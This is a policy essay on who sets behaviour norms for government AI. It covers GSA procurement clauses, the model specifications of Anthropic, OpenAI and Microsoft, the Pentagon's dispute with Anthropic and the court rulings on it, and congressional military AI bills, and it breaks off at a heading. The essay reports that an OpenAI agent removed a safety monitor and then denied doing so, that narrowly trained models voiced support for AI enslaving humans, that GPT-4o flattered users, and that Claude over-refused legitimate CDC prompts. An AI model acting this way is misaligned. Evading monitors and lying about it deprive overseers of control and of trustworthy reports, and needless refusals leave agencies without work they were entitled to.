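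Comment systems were vulnerable to mass fakery before modern chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, and that a single college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a language model far weaker than today's to send 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid program. These made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the plan, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew them.

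A flood of comments would matter less if agencies weighed only the arguments, since repeating a bad argument doesn't make it better. But someone has to read every comment, and officials may mistake volume for public feeling. Language models could help staff sort comments and help a tenants' group write one as detailed as the procurement coalition's. GSA's docket has about 75 comments, which is no sign of a flood. An agency that asked the public directly what a government chatbot should say about abortion or immigration would be more likely to attract one.

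Slowness is already a problem. GSA took 227 days to go from its first draft to a mandatory clause. Its March draft asked vendors to give agencies 30 days to try a major new version of a model before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days for a minor one. The June draft set notice periods of seven or 30 days, depending on the change, and Kalaskar called even those "unworkable" for companies that sell software as an online service. An agency could therefore consult the public on a norm for one model and apply it to another.

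The delay matters less for general norms. A duty to acknowledge uncertainty will still apply to next year's model, whereas a rule about a particular kind of filter may not. Consultation is only part of the reason for the delay, since the Pentagon issued its templates by internal memo and they still came later than GSA's clause.

GSA issued its clause as a deviation, which got it into contracts without waiting for a full rulemaking but left it easier to reverse. GSA can rescind a deviation by memo, while repealing a final rule normally takes another round of notice and comment. Later GSA leaders could also try to bring back the March ban on refusals the same way, and vendors would then have to argue that the purchasing statute required a comment period first.

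## Developers' model specifications as the default norms of government AI

In its clause, GSA asks vendors to make reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective. That doesn't settle what a benefits assistant should tell an applicant whose brother sleeps on her sofa. Where public rules don't cover a question, the developer's specification applies, so a text that a company wrote for all its customers can govern a public office.

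### How a specification reaches the office

Anthropic uses Claude for part of the work of training models to follow its specification, which it calls a constitution. Claude uses the text to write practice conversations, draft answers that fit it, and rank the alternatives, and Anthropic trains later models on the results. OpenAI has taught its reasoning models the text of its safety rules so that they can reason about the relevant ones before answering. An agency that buys either company's model also gets the behavior this training produced.

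An agency can change some of the developer's defaults through standing instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) placed the hard rules that no customer can override on two levels, root and system, and OpenAI kept that ranking when it reorganized the document on October 29, 2026. Only an explicit instruction can override some defaults, while even a hint in the conversation can override the weakest. An agency therefore often has to know that a default exists before it can replace it. OpenAI can also put its own messages ahead of the agency's, and it acknowledges that customers may not know about these messages.

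Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger anticipated this problem in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), which discusses earlier machine-learning tools. They argue that designing such a tool involves policy choices about goals, acceptable errors and how much discretion to leave to staff, and that agencies adopt these choices without noticing because they treat the purchase like any other. For example, if software advises every applicant by default to report a relative's income, the head of the benefits office may never learn that there was a choice. Had she told caseworkers to give that advice, somebody could have asked for her legal basis and her reasons.

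They want agencies to identify the design choices that amount to policy and make those choices themselves, with expert help and public involvement. An office could not do this for every line of a long specification, but it could for the defaults that affect who gets money. It might well keep the developer's defaults, but an official would at least be responsible for them.

### Three specifications compared

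The table compares Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, OpenAI's reorganized Model Spec and Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is still a draft. Anthropic and Microsoft call a customer such as the benefits office an "operator", while OpenAI calls it a "developer".

| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Microsoft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Company staff, led by the philosopher Amanda Askell | Company staff | Company staff |
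| Who else had a say | Outside experts and earlier Claude models gave feedback | OpenAI surveyed the public in 2025 and invites objections to the new text | Anyone could comment for six weeks |
| Who outranks whom | Anthropic, operators, users, as degrees of trust rather than a strict order | OpenAI, developers, users | The code, operators, users |
| What no customer can change | A short list of absolute bans, such as help with mass-casualty weapons; some basic protections for users | Root rules, and "red lines" against uses such as persecution and mass surveillance | Models never resist shutdown or hide their actions from auditors |
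| Models for governments | Covers only mainline models on general release | Red lines cover every deployment | Covers Microsoft's own MAI models, whoever deploys them |

Microsoft's 37-page draft has the least effect so far. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it will guide models from 2027 onward. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that Microsoft does not yet use it in training and that it does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. An agency that buys Microsoft's Copilot assistant may be getting answers from an OpenAI model, in which case OpenAI's norms apply. Under the draft, one of Microsoft's own MAI models should fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, so a public office's assistant that stops halfway through a case may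 be working as designed.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in method than in their lists of forbidden uses. Frazier and Reddie contrast Anthropic's aim of a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" with OpenAI's more explicit directions and hierarchy of instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the October revision widened this difference, partly by removing passages about kindness and loving humanity. He also complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

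Anthropic's constitution is weakest in its coverage of government models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Citizens cannot learn from the public constitution which norms these models follow. OpenAI's red lines apply everywhere, but its promise to be open about the important rules behind its models' behavior covers only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages business customers to be equally open but does not require it. A benefits office could therefore run a customized assistant without telling applicants anything about its rules.

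### Political questions and concentrated power

Anthropic compares Claude's role in political matters to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default Claude should keep its opinions on questions like abortion to itself, give balanced information, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. OpenAI also makes objectivity a default. Newsroom America reports that a customer or user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the person would like. Training that achieved this would reduce the tendency Törnberg and Schimmel measured, in which models shift their political positions to suit the person asking.

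These are decent norms for a public office, and they are less partisan than the president's order, which singles out one dogma by name. A company can clearly write a good rule about neutrality, whether or not it has the right to.

The two companies disagree more about power. Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. It wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can check the power, and whether the action is done openly.

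This could protect citizens against a government that told its assistant to make registering to vote harder for opposition supporters. It also means that a model judges the legitimacy of the government using it, by criteria a company wrote. OpenAI is warier of this, and explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI's red lines rule out using its models to erode participation in civic processes, and somebody has to decide what that covers, so OpenAI does some of the same judging.

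### The benefits office under two specifications

Suppose the office tells its assistant not to discuss the exemption for temporary guests, and to advise applicants to report a relative's income whenever it is unclear who belongs to the household. The applicant asks whether she has to report her brother's pay.

OpenAI ranks the office's instruction above her question unless the instruction conflicts with something higher. The 2025 specification prohibited lying and withholding facts that would change a user's understanding, but a developer could explicitly override that rule. If that is still so, a GPT model would probably advise her to report the income without mentioning the exemption. The root rule against breaking the law is most likely to prevent this, but the model would have to recognize that the office's instruction was unlawful.

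Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude helps with, but not turn it against its users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can ask elsewhere. Claude would probably tell her that it can't advise on part of her question and that a caseworker can. She still wouldn't hear about the exemption, but she would know there is something to ask about, and asking could save her money.

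The official's list of likely fraudsters raises a different problem, because the people on it are not using the assistant. Suppose the official wants to rank claimants by missed appointments and postcode, and no law forbids using postcodes. A GPT model would probably produce the list, since a routine fraud check is not persecution and OpenAI does not want its models to refuse because of their own politics. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harm to third parties, including unfairness to vulnerable groups, against the value of the task. Claude might produce the list with a warning that postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, leave postcode out and tell the official, or decline.

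An official would reasonably prefer the more predictable model, and a claimant from a poor district might prefer the other one. The two models would differ less on the voter's question about whether the policy is fair. Both companies let a customer ask for one-sided arguments, so either model could defend the government's policy if the office told it to.

These answers follow from the texts, but a real model might behave differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. An office should put the question about the brother to the actual model many times before relying on either document.

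### What the public knows about real deployments

The US Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff access to ChatGPT in September 2025 and told them to watch for bias and treat the answers as suggestions. Those instructions were norms for employees, while the model's own norms came from OpenAI except where somebody changed them. California says its assistant Poppy is meant to help state employees explore AI's productivity benefits, but a resident can't learn from that how Poppy handles an unclear rule.

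In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its main website for public services, starting with help for people looking for work. This case resembles the benefits-office example. The announcement promised users control over their data, including what the assistant remembers. Anyone can read Anthropic's constitution, but a job seeker would also need to read the standing instructions to know whether the assistant puts her interests or the department's budget first when a rule is unclear.

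The budget office's memo lets federal agencies ask vendors for instructions and filters, but the vendors give them to the agency, not the public. Frazier and Reddie add that no law requires developers to disclose the training choices that shape a model's character. They worry more about many small decisions than about one dramatic one. A congressional office that uses Claude might consider policy options that an office using Grok never sees, and years of exposure to one model's way of framing problems could change how officials think.

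### Knowledge, speed and independence

Developers know things about training that a legislature would have trouble learning. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that Claude always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. If Claude learned to follow the rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might also learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself before it helps people, and behave that way elsewhere. A government rule such as "Advise applicants to report the income to be safe" could have the same effect.

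There is good evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread like this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. A parliamentary committee drafting rules for a benefits assistant would need someone who knew about such results, but it wouldn't follow that this person should decide whose interest the assistant serves.

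Speed is a clearer advantage. When an April 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, whereas GSA's clause took months to become mandatory.

Control of a private developer also doesn't change when a new administration takes office. A company that sells to both parties has a reason to write norms both can live with, and early in 2026 Anthropic accepted the loss of federal business rather than drop two limits on military use. But a developer's owner can still influence its model. In July 2025, xAI explained that its Grok model had been searching for what the company or Elon Musk might have said on a topic, to align itself with the company. An office that asked Grok whether its benefits policy was fair could have received an answer based on Musk's opinion.

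### No mandate, and a business to protect

Gilad Abiri makes the democratic case against developers in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). He credits Anthropic for writing its principles down, since people can criticize a text they can read, but objects that the public did not write them. People accept laws they dislike partly because the laws come from a political community they belong to, and a company's constitution does not come from one. The constitution also doesn't explain why a model reached a particular decision.

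Abiri proposes that citizens deliberate over a public constitution for AI and that special courts apply it to disputes, building up case law that developers then use in training. The courts are useful because general principles soon fail to settle specific cases. If a court ruled that a brother staying on the sofa is not part of the household, the ruling could become a training example. A public constitution is hard to imagine for a consumer chatbot with users in a hundred countries, but easier for a government's AI, which serves a public that already has a legislature and courts.

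The specifications themselves reflect their developers' business interests. The 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of the company's three goals, which is sensible for OpenAI but gives it a reason to prefer cautious answers over useful ones. An article summarized in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* praises the detail of Anthropic's text but says that the company's interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. This criticism is a little harsh, because Anthropic asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people.

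OpenAI gives customers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive in an open market. That may hold for shopping assistants, but it doesn't apply to a government benefits office, which has no competitors.

Developers can also change their norms whenever they like. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that the company publishes each version but will not announce every revision in a blog post. Standing instructions are harder to track. Lawfare observes that they can change rapidly and that Anthropic publishes Claude's while other labs keep theirs private. When Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. The episode supports Mowshowitz's worry, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that whoever has access to the top-level rules could direct the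 whole system toward any objective.

*AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former manager at the cryptocurrency organization Arbitrum, compares this with Arbitrum's constitution, which members can amend only by a vote that takes at least 37 days. A similar waiting period would give an agency time to test a new norm before it reached applicants. But a formal amendment procedure can still leave most people without a say. The essay reports that only about 10% of Arbitrum's members took part in votes, and that one spending plan passed because its backers held enough tokens.

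### Whether governments can buy elsewhere

A defender of private norms can answer that a government that objects to one vendor's norms can choose another vendor. Competition does give governments leverage over price. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for a dollar. The changes to GSA's clause suggest that competition also gives governments leverage over contract terms.

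Choosing between vendors works less well for behavior norms, because each model comes with a whole set of them. An office can't combine Anthropic's protections for users with OpenAI's stricter chain of command, and it can't easily tell which set it would prefer without testing each model on the office's own cases. Once the office has written instructions, trained staff and connected the assistant to its records, switching is expensive, and the new vendor's norms would also be written by a private company.

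Open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, let a government escape a developer's norms more completely. Public universities in Switzerland released one called Apertus in 2025. However, the strongest open models are Chinese, and other developers have struggled to remove the Chinese government's official positions from them. Retraining a model also requires the expertise that governments turn to developers for. Still, a benefits office could manage with a weaker model more easily than an intelligence agency could, because explaining household rules doesn't require the most capable one.

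Large buyers can also ask a developer for a version with different norms. Claude Gov shows that this can work, though it moved the norms further from public view. A county benefits office is too small a customer to get its own model, so it will mostly have to take the standard one.

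## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: who has the last word on refusals

The Pentagon is a big enough customer to press a developer for different norms, and in 2026 it pressed Anthropic. It wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. By the end of September, one federal court had found that the government illegally punished Anthropic in this dispute, and another had upheld the company's exclusion from military systems.

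### Two limits and a deadline

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always included the two limits, and the Pentagon did not seem to object at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

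That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and lethal decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions. His point about reliability is an engineering judgment that better test results could change. His point about surveillance concerns what the law should say, which is much further from a developer's expertise.

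On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position a rule. His memo rejecting models with ideological "tuning" also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept that language. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defense supplies, to force the company to provide Claude without the limits.

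Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post that called the company "woke". Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3, and within days the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

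### Two courts and two statutes

The determination rested on two procurement laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them, so on March 9 Anthropic sued both there and in California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to military contractors and the label under the first law. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching vendors. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims but rejected the argument that the president had exceeded his powers.

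Lin found very little support for the label. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Michael also complained in the memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took as direct evidence of retaliation for protected speech.

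The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the label while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

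Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On those definitions Anthropic's motive does not matter. (CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case.)

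Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She wrote that the majority's reading turns a contractor from a risk into a certain manipulator once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

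Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage. But the majority's reading has some support, because Congress included the word "maliciously" in only one item on the list when it could have required bad intent throughout.

| Question | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a military system | "Any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
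| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes, it punished public criticism | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Which measures did the court review? | The president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the label under the first law | The exclusion from Pentagon systems and related contracts under the second law |

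Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the statutes use different words. Their findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, even though Lin also judged the president's ban and a boycott that reached far beyond military work. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, so its ruling did not lift Lin's orders against those broader measures.

Lin ruled on how the government had treated Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had stayed within his powers when he excluded the company. Neither court decided what limits a military model should have. The Pentagon could have declined to sign a contract with the two limits even if Anthropic had won every ruling, and the Pentagon's victory does not oblige Anthropic to sell it a model without them.

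On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in late November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

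### The case for "any lawful use"

Suppose a warship's crew uses an AI to decide which of forty incoming drones to shoot down first, and an officer approves its choices in batches. Whether this is lethal autonomous warfare depends on how much the officer really decides, and somebody has to settle that before the drones arrive. If Anthropic sets the limit on such warfare, it has a claim to interpret that limit, even though voters cannot remove its chief executive.

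Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operations beyond those limits. Still, calling a vendor during an attack is a terrible procedure, and an official who heard the idea would have good reason to want the limits removed. The D.C. Circuit majority shared this worry. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

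Other vendors could set limits that people who like Anthropic's two limits would hate. A vendor with large sales in China might forbid the use of its model in the defense of Taiwan. Another, whose owner opposes sanctions on Russia, might forbid the use of its model to enforce them. If a private company may decide which lawful missions the military can carry out with a tool the military depends on, the public gets whatever limits its suppliers happen to believe in. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's clause, and it does not depend on trusting the current administration.

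Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, makes a moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a mission-critical vendor keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the tool will do. That is a reason to stop buying from Anthropic, but it does not explain why a company that makes trucks for the Army should have to stop using Claude for payroll, as Hegseth's order required. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that requirement.

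### How much "lawful" rules out

The Pentagon's clause is weak because the law permits a lot. For example, an analyst might buy a large file of phone locations from a data broker. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it buys.

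With human analysts, the agency could follow perhaps a few hundred of the people in the file. A capable model could go through everyone in a city and list who attends which mosque, protest or abortion clinic. Most people used to be protected by the shortage of analysts, and the model removes that protection without any change in the law. Amodei's point about surveillance is persuasive here.

Government lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful, and a court may never review their answer. People on the analyst's list would not know they were on it, so they could hardly sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had monitored them or was about to.

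The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it. In these two areas, then, "any lawful use" lets the executive write much of the norm and interpret it, even though the phrase sounds like deference to the legislature.

None of this shows that Anthropic should fill the gap. If the law is too thin, the obvious remedy is a better law, and members of Congress have proposed several. A vendor's limit also covers only its own product. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. At most, Anthropic's limits were a reasonable stopgap. The company stated them openly, the Pentagon could avoid them by buying elsewhere, and the dispute drew attention to questions Congress had left open.

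### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published on February 28 let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". On Anthropic's two concerns, the terms mostly referred to existing rules. The models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and any handling of private information would comply with the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes.

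Such terms add little to the word "lawful". But OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen it. That would help if a future Secretary weakened the directive on autonomous weapons, but not with the location file, since the government already considered buying the data legal.

Critics made this point immediately, and OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the terms within days. The new terms prohibit intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its models under this contract without a further modification. The word "intentionally" leaves room for data on Americans that analysts collect while looking for someone else. But the amended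 term seems to forbid the analyst's list, which the original probably allowed. The amendments did not change the weapons term.

In an internal memo quoted by the Northern District of California, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to in the original deal "safety theater". The amendment makes that judgment look too harsh about the surveillance safeguards. It also weakens the Pentagon's position, because it suggests that officials could accept a contractual limit stricter than current law when another company asked for it.

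OpenAI also said it kept full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other controls around its models, and would run the models on cloud servers. On paper, that gives it more power to stop a task than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not access Claude once it was deployed. If the Pentagon's main fear was a model that stops in the middle of an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. The government's lawyers conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and said their objection was that they did not trust Anthropic.

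### A contract term, a trained refusal and a decision not to sell

Anthropic's "restrictions" work in different ways, and no single party should prevail on all of them, though much of the argument about the case treats them as one thing.

The two limits were contract terms, which bind people and not the model, so they would not have stopped Claude from answering an officer who asked it to draft a plan for monitoring Americans. Anthropic could not have seen the request, and at most could have claimed a breach of contract later, if it ever found out. The government should have the last word on which contract terms it signs, because it answers to voters for how the military behaves. But the Pentagon had accepted both limits before it decided they were intolerable, and the government should keep to the terms it has signed until it renegotiates them or the contract ends.

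A refusal that a developer trains into a model is more worrying for a commander, because it happens on the spot and there may be nobody to appeal to. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The best-documented case was less serious. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon used Claude Gov instead, whose monitoring software can't intervene in what the model does.

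Neither the developer nor the military should have complete control over trained refusals. The developer knows most about the side effects of adding or removing one, and the military knows what its missions require. A sensible division would let the developer decide what it trains, provided it tells the military about every refusal it knows of and lets the military test the model on realistic missions. The military would then decide whether to deploy the model and for what. It could plan around a known refusal much as it plans around an aircraft's maximum altitude.

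Some refusals should remain under an "any lawful use" clause. American soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and the clause does not cover a model's help with such an order. But a model often sees only part of the situation, so it will sometimes mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one. That is a reason to keep these refusals narrow and to have a person ready to take over the task.

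The company should decide whether to sell at all, except in a real emergency. If it refuses, it may lose the contract and has no right to complain. Congress has provided for emergencies in the Defense Production Act, but nobody has tested whether the government can use the act to make a developer retrain a model. Hegseth threatened to use the act in the same meeting where he threatened to call Anthropic a security risk. Lin noted that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger.

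A vendor's right to refuse means little if using it can ruin the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The D.C. Circuit's ruling permits only some of those measures, but it could still discourage vendors from disclosing the refusals they train into their models, because the majority held it against Anthropic that the company "admits" to training restrictions into Claude. If vendors kept quiet, the military would first learn of these refusals when a model refused an order.

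## Congress's military AI bills: detailed statutes or delegation

After the rulings on Anthropic, contracts and Pentagon policy still set the limits on military AI. A week before Hegseth's deadline, Rozenshtein (2026) had argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Congress should set them by statute. He accepted that a company may choose its customers and that the military must control its own tools, since nobody wants Lockheed Martin to sell the government a fighter jet and then decide how to use it. But he objected to a defense secretary and a chief executive negotiating the rules without any democratic input, in agreements their successors could undo.

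Rozenshtein wrote that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. He thought it was too easy to side with Anthropic out of distrust of the Trump administration, and asked readers to imagine a president in 2029 whose vendor, perhaps xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who cheered Anthropic would want that president to be free to drop the vendor.

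Congress could restrict which systems the military buys, tell vendors what to build into them or leave out, and require public reports. It already regulates ordinary weapons purchases in detail, but on AI it had mostly asked for committees and procedures. According to the legal research institute LawAI, the defense act for 2026 created a steering committee on future AI and a framework for assessing models. Rozenshtein makes a good case that Congress has the best claim to write the rules, but that doesn't show it would write good ones or pass any. The bills of 2026 are some evidence on both questions.

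### Five bills and one targeting system

In May and June 2026, several senators introduced military AI bills shortly before the Senate began work on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them section by section. All the bills in the table leave the Pentagon some choices.

| Sponsor | What the bill fixes in law | What it leaves to the Pentagon |
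|---|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin | Bans on AI for launching nuclear weapons, for monitoring or targeting people in the US, and for lethal force without human judgment | The secretary may waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system errs no more often than trained people |
| Adam Schiff | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; targeting records; tests with a realistic civilian presence | Rules on the chain of command; the time, area and targets allowed in each engagement |
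| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Certification, and testing throughout a system's life | How much human judgment each category of system needs; exemptions for "safer and more reliable" weapons under continuous supervision, if Congress does not object |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Testing, monitoring and audit trails; human review of uncertain outputs | Test benchmarks; delays in telling Congress about some systems when disclosure could endanger national security |
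| Mark Kelly | Design features, tests and training that help commanders understand and control a weapon; targeting records | Most of the content of that training |

The bills would have different effects on an AI system that recommends targets for air strikes, with officers approving each one. Schiff's bill would hold a particular commander responsible for the strikes. Coons and Reed would have the Pentagon assign the system to a category and set the level of human judgment for it. Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain recommendations to a person for further review, and Kelly's would train the officers to understand the system. Slotkin's ban would matter only if the officers were no longer involved or their approval became a formality. None of the bills sets a minimum time for an officer to consider a target, although the value of the approval depends heavily on it. In the first 24 hours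 of the 2026 campaign against Iran, the US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, or more than one every minute and a half.

Slotkin's condition on errors is well drafted because Congress would not have to amend it every time the technology improved. In early tests, the Pentagon's Maven targeting software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A weapon that performed this badly could not get the waiver, but a much more accurate one might.

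A single bill can combine detail with delegation. Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has a strict rule for drones and other unmanned weapons that lose contact with their operators. Developers must design them so that "the system does not autonomously select and engage" targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". Engineers can build to that rule, and inspectors can test for it. But an enemy who knew the rule could jam the radio link to limit what the drone may attack. The rule may also have a loophole. It covers whole types of targets as well as individual ones, so selecting one model of tank in advance might satisfy it for every tank of that model.

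The same bill is much less specific about command and leaves the secretary to write the rules. It provides that within 90 days "the Secretary shall promulgate rules for clear chain of command and command hierarchy". These rules must mirror those for operations without AI, which narrows the secretary's choice.

Schiff's bill also draws on the Pentagon's expertise while limiting its discretion. It holds the department to its own 2020 AI ethics principles as they stood on January 1, 2025. A later secretary could revise the principles after 30 days' public notice, but could not weaken the legal standard by doing so.

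### What reached the defense bill

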